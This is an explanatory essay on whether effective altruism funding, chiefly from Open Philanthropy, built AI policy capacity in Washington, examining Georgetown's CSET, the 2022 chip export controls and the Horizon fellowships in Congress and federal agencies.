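# Did effective altruism money build more AI policy capacity in Washington than its label destroyed?

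## The money, the label and what is being weighed

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Quartz traces it to 2007 and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and dates the name to 2011. The movement first focused on global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare. Part of it later prioritized catastrophic risks from AI, including human extinction.

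That priority brought the movement to Washington. From 2019 on, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, funded think tanks, fellowships and research staff working on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. By September 2026, senior officials in the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism by name. The dispute is over whether the money built more AI policy capacity than its association with the movement destroyed.

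### One fortune, three names

Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff. Tuna recalled in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview, that they chose to partner with GiveWell instead of hiring. The joint project started as GiveWell Labs, took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became independent in June 2017. Its researchers choose causes and recommend grants, most of which Good Ventures funds. Tuna chairs the grantmaker and sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive sits on the grantmaker's board.

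On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) lists three reasons. The organisation had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" but now advised many donors. Outsiders confused it with better-known organisations. The word "open" dated from when staff published notes on nearly every conversation with an expert, which they no longer did. Effective altruism is not on the list. Ten months later the chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the movement's label "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", though he still endorsed the movement's aim and said that Coefficient funds much of its infrastructure. It is guesswork whether that baggage influenced the renaming.

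Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give over $4 billion. Smith reported $7 billion from all donors by September 2026, with $2 billion expected in 2026 alone. About half of that $2 billion goes to GiveWell's global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

It is hard to derive a figure for AI policy from these totals. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, but that sum covers technical research as well as policy work. The recent growth is also partly technical. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) records a rise in technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The new donors have probably done little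 to spread the cost of AI policy, since the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health.

### Why the funder paid for policy work so early

Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* set out the case for this work in 2016, using the organisation's three criteria for comparing causes. He considered the work important because he saw at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He considered it neglected because the only private funder of similar size he knew of was Elon Musk, whose attention had moved to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory. He worried most about tractability,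 because the technology might also be a century away and work on it might be wasted.

Karnofsky wrote that government regulation of AI at that time "would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive", because it could slow a useful technology or drive research underground or abroad. He feared that people funded to think about the misuse of AI would have an incentive to publicise it, and so make bad rules more likely. He wanted to fund institutions that could give credible public advice on whether and when to regulate, even if they advised against it for years. He also planned fellowships to increase the number of people who understood both the technology and its risks. One of his reservations was that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing one another's views in an "echo chamber". This account shows that the programme did not begin as a campaign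 for regulation, but it covers only the funder's own stated intentions and cannot show what grantees went on to do.

*Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, which Muehlhauser published in the winter of 2020, when Joe Biden was president-elect, opens with a precedent from the end of the Cold War. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for its members, among them Ash Carter, to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. One member stayed behind to help the senators' aides draft a bill, and by 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Because the foundations had paid for the expertise in advance, it was available when the politicians needed it. Muehlhauser offered the case only as an example of how much technology governance can achieve, not as a claim that AI resembles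 loose nuclear weapons.

His difficulty was that nobody knew which AI policies to want. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might hand the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty" and showed its price with a sum. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 per cent chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. Now suppose that a third of the bad luck is worse than nothing, so that the grant has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm:

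0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20 units.

The chance of success is the same, but the grant is worth half as much. A funder that reasons this way will tolerate many failures but avoid grants that might backfire. The harms in Muehlhauser's examples all come from mistaken policy. He did not discuss damage to a grantee's reputation from the funder's name, which would lower a grant's expected value in the same way.

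Open Philanthropy therefore leaned towards spending that looked useful whichever policies turned out to be right. Muehlhauser described four kinds:

- research into how AI may develop and which policies would help, for example at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford;
- research and advocacy for the few goals that staff had come to trust, such as better methods for making sure that an advanced system is safe to rely on;
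- field-building, through scholarships, career advice and support for new institutions;
- training and advice for governments and companies, from grantees such as the Wilson Center, which ran AI seminars for congressional and executive branch staff, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received $55 million in 2019.

Open Philanthropy's list of its AI governance grants from 2015 to 2020 has 37 entries. Its staff roughly guessed that 22 of them went almost entirely to governance work. Fourteen of those 22 date from 2020. Nine of the 22 went to four Washington institutions: the Georgetown centre, the Wilson Center, the Center for a New American Security and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The last three are older than effective altruism. Muehlhauser wrote that grantees didn't need to be interested in transformative AI, as long as their work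 seemed likely to improve the outcome. A defence analyst could therefore draw a salary from the fund without sharing the movement's philosophy or knowing much about it.

The funder has kept to much the same rule. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered most grantees between $200,000 and $2 million a year. It excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks, but Coefficient Giving told applicants that it expected many strong candidates to disagree with its staff.

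### How the label acquired a cost

There were signs of trouble before the scandals. In 2022 a political action committee set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put $11 million behind Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate in Oregon who had worked at an Oxford institute close to the movement. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reports that one constituent called Flynn "Mr. Creepy Funds". Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and Bankman-Fried, the best-known effective altruist in the world, soon faced fraud charges. Moskovitz said the movement had either encouraged the misconduct or supplied an excuse for it, and that "Either is bad" (Beaty and Gamboa, *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*, 2022). Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized.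 Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) makes clear that Moskovitz's fortune was separate from Bankman-Fried's, but both men had backed the movement.

In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) described Open Philanthropy's support for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. A month later, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the effective altruism movement. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the movement's reputation had already "cratered". An OpenAI spokesman denied that any director was an effective altruist, but The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* noted that McCauley sat on the board of a leading effective altruist charity. *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective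 altruism* (Roberts, 2023) acknowledged that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed to the firing, but predicted that the affair would make the movement less popular.

### Two claims and the terms for testing them

Some people claim that effective altruist money created most of Washington's expertise on frontier AI. Others claim that association with the movement led policymakers to reject the people and ideas it funded. Both claims may be true. Comparing them requires four terms that the two sides often use loosely or not at all.

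*AI policy capacity* means the people, institutions and usable research that let government understand and act on AI. The Wilson Center's seminars added to it whenever a congressional aide left able to question a company's claims about its own model.

*Label cost* means access, trust, jobs or votes lost because others associate a person, group or proposal with effective altruism. For example, a Senate office might like a candidate's work but hire someone else after learning that effective altruism money paid for it.

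The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the money, including what other funders would have done. If another foundation would have paid for the same seminars two years later, the grant added only two years of seminars.

The *attributable share* is the part of existing capacity that would not exist without effective altruist money. Suppose a city has twelve AI analysts. The movement's donors pay ten of them, but other donors would have paid six of those ten. The attributable share is then four in twelve, not ten.

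Most of the evidence for what the money achieved describes who paid, which is the ten in that example. Matsakis found in October 2023 that most of the new AI policy think tanks in Washington had links to effective altruism. Her finding covers only the new arrivals, and a link does not always mean funding. Eric Gastfriend, a founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had helped to start an effective altruism group at Harvard, but he told her that he was paying for the whole project himself. Berger made a stronger claim. When Smith asked him whether organisations such as Redwood Research, a technical safety group and Coefficient grantee, would exist without philanthropy, he said they "clearly would not". But he was judging his own grants, and philanthropy is a wider category than effective altruist money.

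Losses, like gains, must be measured against what would have happened otherwise. Lost access counts as harm from the label only if the same person, with the same views, would have had that access with another donor's money. This test helps to distinguish three kinds of harm that look alike from the outside.

Some harm comes from the funding arrangement itself. Fortune (2023) summarised Bordelon's findings as covert influence by an organisation with ties to leading AI firms, and relayed critics' fear that a focus on long-term risk would distract Washington. A billionaire with no philosophy would have drawn the same complaint for paying people in congressional offices. This harm counts against the grants, but changing the label would not remove it.

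The movement's scandals did a different kind of harm. Open Philanthropy and its grantees did not cause the losses of FTX's customers, yet anyone with a known connection to effective altruism had to answer for them. Matsakis reported that by October 2023 Daniel Colson, who had founded the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute that year and had once helped to organise effective altruist student groups, was trying to distance himself from the movement. Harm of this kind comes from the label alone, although Colson's behaviour shows only that he expected it.

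Some people oppose AI regulation whatever its supporters call themselves. Forlini attributes the Trump administration's resistance to fears that rules would help China gain ground and that a slowdown would crash a stock market lifted by AI shares. Neither fear depends on who funded a think tank. Karnofsky had similar concerns in 2016, when he warned that talk of AI risk could turn researchers who disliked regulation against the whole subject. A bill that fails for such reasons would have failed without the label. The label should be blamed only in the harder cases, where it helped existing opponents win over a legislator or official whom the argument about China had not persuaded.

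## Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to Georgetown University to start a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET studies how new technologies, especially AI, affect national and international security. It had operated for almost four years when ChatGPT was released, and it does not present itself as part of effective altruism. Its record therefore helps show how much policy capacity early funding could build, and whether people associate an institution with effective altruism even if it never adopted the label.

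### What the funder wanted

CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency and sat on a national commission on AI that Congress created in 2018. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy explained that it made the grant because it expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI, through spending or regulation. It thought the results would depend on details that nobody could yet foresee, and it wanted officials to have good advice when the time came. Matheny told Friedman, in *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center*, that demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than the supply.

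Open Philanthropy also hoped to change how security officials think. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, had argued in the report *Technology Roulette* that these officials often equate technological superiority with security. A country can have the best weapons and still suffer accidents or stumble into an arms race. Open Philanthropy agreed, and feared that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make the most serious risks from AI much worse.

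Open Philanthropy also listed its reservations. CSET's advice might come too early to be useful, and by drawing attention to AI and security, CSET might provoke premature regulation. The grant also depended heavily on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support if he left. None of the listed risks concerned the funder's own reputation, although Matheny appealed to it partly because of values that any effective altruist would recognise. It believed that he shared its interest in "cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible".

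Most of his colleagues had more conventional Washington careers. William Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology, Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the military's court of appeals. Of the seven other founding staff Open Philanthropy described, only Helen Toner had worked there.

### The renewal

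Matheny left for the White House in 2021. Dewey Murdick, who had led CSET's data science, replaced him. Open Philanthropy then increased its support. Bordelon put the new money at $42 million, the same figure CSET announced in August 2021. Open Philanthropy's record of the main grant lists $38.92 million, and a separate biosecurity grant probably explains the difference.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
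|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launch of CSET |
| January 2021 | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support |
| August 2021 or soon after | $3.33 million over three years | Study of bioscience research that could also serve as a weapon |

Open Philanthropy's last two grants total $42.25 million. All four total $105.25 million, which is consistent with CSET's statement that its funding for 2019 to 2025 exceeded $100 million. Bordelon's figure leaves out the $8 million grant from January. With that included, the grants after the first total about $50 million.

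In *CSET receives $42 million grant, set to self-fund through 2025*, a report in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, Murdick called the first grant "basically a risk" and the renewal a validation. But the renewal reflected the judgment of one donor, which had chosen the project itself, so evidence of what the money achieved has to come from the centre's work.

### Reports, data and people

By the summer of 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. For 2023, CSET (2023) counted 63 full-time staff, eight testimonies and more than 300 briefings. These totals measure activity but don't show whether anyone acted on what they heard.

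The research is better evidence of capacity, because much of it relies on material that a congressional office could not easily collect. CSET employs data scientists, software engineers and translators alongside its policy analysts. By the end of 2023 it had translated 510 foreign documents, most of them Chinese, and published 192 of the translations. It holds nearly 60 datasets, according to CSET's *Who We Are*. One public tool maps the supply chain for advanced chips and shows which countries control each stage.

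CSET's work on talent covers immigration, education and the supply of skilled workers. A national advisory committee on AI took up CSET's recommendations on immigration in its first report, in May 2023. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a dataset on cybersecurity workers that researchers built from more than 513 million LinkedIn profiles.

CSET's analysts read nearly 3,000 contract awards to find out which companies were selling AI to the Chinese military. CSET (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal covered the findings as an exclusive in 2025, and that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, gave the main speech at a conference based partly on them.

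Little of this work concerns the catastrophic risks that first drew Open Philanthropy to AI. CSET did hold a workshop with Google DeepMind on frontier AI in July 2023, and another in the summer of 2025 on AI systems that take over AI research. It also pays for outside technical work on making advanced systems reliable. But most of its reports are about China, chips, workers and military uses. This focus fits Muehlhauser's rule that grantees need not share the funder's main concern. So the grants bought much expertise on AI and security, but rather less on the dangers of frontier models.

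CSET supplied officials as well as reports. In 2021 it said that former staff were working at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress, and that current staff held fellowships in the legislative and executive branches. Matheny went on to oversee technology and national security policy for the Biden White House, and later ran RAND. Saif Khan, who had written much of CSET's research on chips, joined the National Security Council in April 2021. The grant can't be credited with all of their expertise, since Matheny had held senior government posts before CSET existed and could have returned to government without it. The case for crediting CSET is stronger for younger researchers, who acquired a specialism there that officials then wanted.

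### The October 2022 controls on chips

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, supercomputers and the means of making advanced chips. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the rule as the most expansive export control action in decades. It is the most consequential policy with a plausible link to CSET.

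Companies train advanced AI on specialised chips, and only a few firms in a few countries can design those chips, manufacture them or build the machines that make them. A government that controls one of these stages can therefore cut off a rival. CSET published a paper on the importance of AI chips in 2020, then mapped the supply chain to show where the United States and its allies had such control. CSET says it was the first to point out how much these chips mattered for AI and national security. That claim is hard to check, but the work clearly predates the rule.

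Matheny and Khan both moved from the center to White House jobs dealing with technology and national security in 2021, when the administration was working out its approach to China.

In 2022 CSET publicised its finding that the Chinese military relied on American technology, and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, for its AI chips. Emily Weinstein, a CSET research fellow, testified that year before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on lessons from the controls imposed on Russia. She proposed a new international system of export controls. The commission advises Congress and does not write Commerce Department rules, so her testimony is evidence that she had access to the debate, but not that she helped draft the rules.

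On 1 September, news emerged that the government had blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls this a partial disclosure that caused confusion. The full rule followed five weeks later. In December, Weinstein explained its likely effects in *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC*, an interview with Nelson (2022). CSET later studied whether Chinese companies could get round the rule by renting the same chips through cloud services, and explained the revised controls of October 2023. This work was useful, but it all came after the original rule and so cannot have influenced it.

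A year later, CSET claimed credit fairly carefully, writing that its work "helped inform thinking across multiple administrations" on Chinese access to chipmaking equipment. It did not claim to have inspired the controls on the chips themselves or connect any provision of the rule to a particular report. In the magazine feature *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, several former officials said the bureaucratic skill of their colleague Tarun Chhabra, a White House official, was central to the chip strategy.

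CSET had done the relevant analysis early, and two of its former staff held relevant posts when the administration made its decision. The record does not show that the decision would have been different without them. The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips in 2020, and a Democratic White House had its own reasons to go further. CSET's most likely contribution was to make the controls more precise or to bring them forward, though even that is inferred from who held which posts and when.

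It is also unclear whether Open Philanthropy should count the rule as a success. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States would seek as large a lead as possible in key technologies, instead of trying to stay just a couple of generations ahead. Open Philanthropy had founded CSET partly because it thought Washington cared too much about technological superiority. A funder who believes that an American lead leaves more time for caution can still count the rule as a success, but one who fears an arms race may see it as a harm that the grant helped to cause. Officials also disagree about whether the policy works. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary whose department issued the rule, said near the end of Biden's term that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". The grant had looked safe because it paid for advice instead of advocacy, but it has what Muehlhauser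 calls sign uncertainty, meaning that it is unclear whether its effect was good or bad.

### One donor and the question of independence

Bordelon wrote in 2023 that CSET's funding came "almost entirely" from Open Philanthropy. The centre's own list of donors makes it possible to test the charge. CSET's report for 2023 places Open Philanthropy alone in a band of $100 million and above. Three donors, the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, had each given between $1 million and $6 million, and nine others had given less. If every other donor gave the least that its band allows, they gave about $4.8 million between them. If they all gave the most, the total is about $22.4 million. Open Philanthropy's share of the gifts was therefore between

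105.25 ÷ (105.25 + 22.4) ≈ 82 per cent

and

105.25 ÷ (105.25 + 4.8) ≈ 96 per cent.

"Almost entirely" is a fair description at the upper end of the range and a slight exaggeration at the lower end. No other funder came close to Open Philanthropy, whose founding grant was worth $11 million a year. The Hewlett Foundation gave $300,000 over two years in December 2023, and its *Georgetown University* records a one-year grant of $275,000 in October 2024.

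Tessa Baker, CSET's spokeswoman, did not dispute that Open Philanthropy was the largest donor. She told Bordelon that CSET kept "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised the harms AI was already doing. CSET's *Funding Policy* states that questions from policymakers and proposals from staff determine the research agenda, and that CSET does not lobby. Under the policy, employees must disclose outside interests that overlap with their work, and Georgetown's rules on financial conflicts of interest apply to everyone.

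CSET's output mostly supports this reply. The centre devoted a lot of effort to immigration and Chinese procurement, which it would be unlikely to do if it took instructions from a funder worried about human extinction. It also surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and used their answers to challenge the popular view that progress in AI depends only on more computing power.

Whatever the rules about research projects, a donor can influence an institution by choosing its founders and then leaving them alone. Open Philanthropy checked Matheny's reputation with defence and intelligence leaders, concluded that he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies, and made its continued support depend on him. Baker's reply answers the charge that the funder dictated conclusions, but not the charge that a single donor decided what kind of people would advise Washington.

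Since then the balance of donors has shifted. Murdick promised at the end of 2023 to diversify CSET's funding. The gifts that CSET lists for 2025 include none from Open Philanthropy, whose earlier grants were due to last through that year. The largest, of $1 million or more each, came from Craig Falls and from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. CSET reports gifts in bands, and the minimums for 2025 add up to about $2.4 million, compared with an average of $15 million a year from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2025. The true total could be much higher because the top band has no ceiling. CSET has probably shrunk a little. In CSET's *Helen Toner wants to be the people's voice*, Toner, by then CSET's director, spoke of a "50-person team".

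The new money poses a different problem because some of it comes from companies whose products CSET's research might lead the government to restrict. Google develops frontier AI, and Nvidia, which gave less than $15,000, sells the chips whose export CSET studies. Open Philanthropy had a view about AI risk, and its main donors held stakes in AI firms, but it did not sell such products.

### Whether the label did any harm

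Any damage to CSET from its association with effective altruism should be visible from late 2023 on, after Bordelon presented it as part of the movement's network in October and the crisis at OpenAI made Toner famous in November. Congress kept inviting CSET staff to testify. Toner testified on AI governance to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2024. In 2025, with Republicans in control of both houses, she testified on trade secrets to a House subcommittee, and Hannas testified to a Senate committee on Chinese technology transfer. CSET's *Helen Toner* records another appearance before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026.

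Georgetown's choice of leader supports the same conclusion. Few people in Washington had a more public connection to the movement than Toner, yet the university made her interim executive director in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner named Interim Executive Director*. Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* now lists her as executive director. A month after her interim appointment, CSET launched an advisory board. Its founding members included Alan Estevez, who had led the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the chip controls, according to CSET's *Advisory Board*.

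This evidence is incomplete because an office that quietly stops calling leaves no record, and neither does a donor who decides not to give. All of these events also came before the administration's attacks of September 2026. Still, if the effective altruism label alone were enough to make offices or donors reject the center, it should have done so in some of these cases.

CSET had several kinds of protection. Its main subject, competition with China, interests both parties. Many of its senior staff came from intelligence and defence. Its reports carry the name of Georgetown, which has taught diplomats for a century. When the Chinese genomics company BGI threatened legal action over a CSET report, a representative said Georgetown stood "fully behind the report", according to the encyclopedia entry *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

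CSET also gave opponents of AI regulation less to oppose. It does not lobby, though its researchers do take positions, and in 2025 three of them argued in the press against a federal ban on state AI laws. Much of its advice also suits a government that wants to beat China. One of its researchers told the BBC that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan contained promising ideas that CSET had recommended. CSET differs from the movement's more exposed grantees in both its views and how it promotes them, so its good standing does not show that the effective altruism label would be harmless to a group that campaigned for strict rules.

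### Early money without the movement's name

The Hoya reported in 2021 that only two other outside organisations, Hewlett and a network of universities, had contributed to CSET since its founding. In those first years CSET built its datasets, published its research on chips and, 18 months before ChatGPT's release, warned that language models could mass-produce disinformation. Another donor might have paid for a similar centre after 2022, when interest in AI had grown, but that centre would have had no chip research to offer in 2020 and no trained staff to send into government in 2021. Effective altruism money therefore probably deserves much of the credit for the institution, its data and its timing. It deserves less for the people, since Hannas and Murdick already had long careers in government and another founding fellow, Ben Buchanan, was already teaching at Georgetown.

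CSET's work did not carry the movement's name, but its donor was public. Friedman named Open Philanthropy in the first sentence of a report on the launch, and the funder published its reasons for the grant. Open Philanthropy did give up control over what CSET studied. CSET takes part of its agenda from policymakers' questions, and judging by its reports, they have asked about China far more often than about catastrophic risks.

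## The Horizon fellowships in Congress and federal agencies

While recruiting for CSET in 2019, Remco Zwetsloot kept meeting people who knew a lot about AI but had never worked in policy. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He found very few programmes that prepared technical people for policy work, so he started one. The Horizon fellowship trains specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, then pays them to work in Congress, a federal agency or a Washington think tank, usually for a year or two. Many fellows work inside the offices that write laws and rules, whereas CSET mostly advises officials from outside. The fellowship therefore brought Open Philanthropy's money closer to government decisions and gave its critics a stronger complaint.

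### From a pilot to a separate institute

Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy, which he knew as CSET's main funder, agreed to incubate the project. In 2021, it advertised the fellowship under its own name. It described the long-term effects of new technologies on society as one of its top priorities, and offered to help people "interested in our priority areas" try out policy work.

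Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records a total of $2,869,940 for the first cohort of 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each, including training and other costs. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits, such as the Brookings Institution. Three joined federal agencies, including the Pentagon's policy office. One joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and one joined a Senate Commerce subcommittee.

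When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked Zwetsloot for highlights of that year, his main example was a fellow's work outside AI, helping the health department run its programme of free Covid tests and masks. Zwetsloot expected many of the benefits to be "nebulous and long-term", because they would depend on having enough people who could answer policymakers' questions.

After one cycle Zwetsloot moved the programme to a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He intended Open Philanthropy to be one funder among several. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, makes it possible to check how far that has happened. The filings record $30.1 million in gifts from 2022 to 2024:

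- Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's political arm and Giving What We Can gave $12.0 million, or 40 per cent.
- Donor-advised funds and similar channels gave $17.7 million, or 59 per cent. These are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants, and the filings name the charity, not the donor.
- Three other foundations, including the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, gave $350,000, or about 1 per cent.

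Donors tied to effective altruism therefore supplied at least 40 per cent of the money and possibly nearly all of it. Horizon says its donors span the ideological spectrum, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund among them. The filings neither confirm nor refute this.

### How a specialist reaches a government office

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) contains Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort. Applicants need no policy experience. They answer written questions, attend interviews and complete a short paid work test, and Horizon checks their references. Successful applicants train part-time and remotely from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. The training ends with a weekend in Washington.

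In April and May, the fellows decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. The offices choose whom to accept, and most fellows receive several offers. Placements usually begin in the summer, with Horizon paying the salary and the host office directing the work.

Fellows earn $130,000 a year. Horizon has added a senior level for 2027, which pays at least $190,000 and typically requires 12 years of experience. Both kinds of fellow serve for 12 months and may renew for a second term. Junior fellows earn a base salary of $78,000, serve for six months and can work only at think tanks. Most fellows earned $105,000 in 2023, when Zwetsloot said he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

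A government office therefore gets a specialist without paying the salary. According to Bordelon, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work on Capitol Hill or in the federal government. For the pilot, Open Philanthropy planned to pay some fellows directly through scholarship grants and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending mainly on what the host required. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science were already running similar fellowships before Horizon.

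### Placements and later careers

Most of the figures on Horizon's results come from Horizon. Its early 2026 job advert, *Program Director (Talent)*, reports more than 100 fellows placed. An earlier advert gives a lower total, as does *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation by Founders Pledge, a group that advises donors.

| Date | Total fellows placed | Where the count appears |
|---|---|---|
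| 2022 | 15 | Good Ventures |
| Undated, after November 2023 | More than 50 | Founders Pledge |
| About mid-2025 | More than 75 | Horizon Institute for Public Service |
| Early 2026 | More than 100 | Horizon Institute for Public Service |

If the latest total includes the pilot, Horizon placed at least 85 people from 2023 to 2025. That is about 28 a year, nearly twice the size of the first cohort.

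On the figures available, fewer than one in five Horizon fellows worked in Congress. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It did not explain how it reached this count, which may leave out some committee posts. By then Horizon had more than 85 fellows and alumni, according to *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on the effective altruism movement's opportunities board. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* reports 15 placements in Congress in 2026 alone.

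Horizon says that over 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. This figure includes jobs at think tanks, so it doesn't show how many alumni work for the government. The fellows had also applied because they wanted this kind of career, and some would have found such jobs without the fellowship.

Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, who all felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. This is better evidence that the programme changed careers, but it comes from a few people who had benefited from it, and Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors. Horizon has probably added specialists to the government, but fewer than its total placements.

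### What Politico reported in October 2023

That autumn the Senate was preparing to legislate on AI, and its majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied mainly on three colleagues: Heinrich and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Bordelon reported in Politico that all three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who wanted the government to license companies that develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

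Bordelon wrote that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". His main evidence was Open Philanthropy's description of the job, which included "drafting legislation" and educating members of Congress about technology, and photographs of at least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich, at a closed Senate forum on AI that September. This evidence showed that the funder expected fellows to help write laws and that fellows had access to important meetings, but it did not connect any fellow to a particular provision.

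The offices gave different accounts of their fellows' work:

- Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan, but said that the senator made "his own, independent decisions on policy".
- Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior aides and that the senator decided policy.
- Young's office said that its fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was concentrating on the senator's work for a national commission on biotechnology.
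- The House Science Committee said that its fellow worked under policy staff to advance the committee's own priorities, among them innovation and American competitiveness.
- An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that includes provisions on AI research. The committee had since hired the fellow full-time.
- Rounds's office did not reply.

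In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. Bordelon also found that Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included this language. Spokespeople for both organisations said that neither screened candidates for their beliefs about long-term risk, and Open Philanthropy had said in the same document that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview.

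These statements are compatible, because a person can be interested in catastrophic risk while doubting that it is likely. Still, a programme that looks for this interest will probably attract more worried applicants than one that doesn't. The current criteria are broader. Rutgers University's notice for the 2027 cohort lists "demonstrated interest in emerging technology" as a criterion and does not mention catastrophe.

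### The argument over conflicts of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He said they also should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might benefit. He described the Horizon fellowship as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress".

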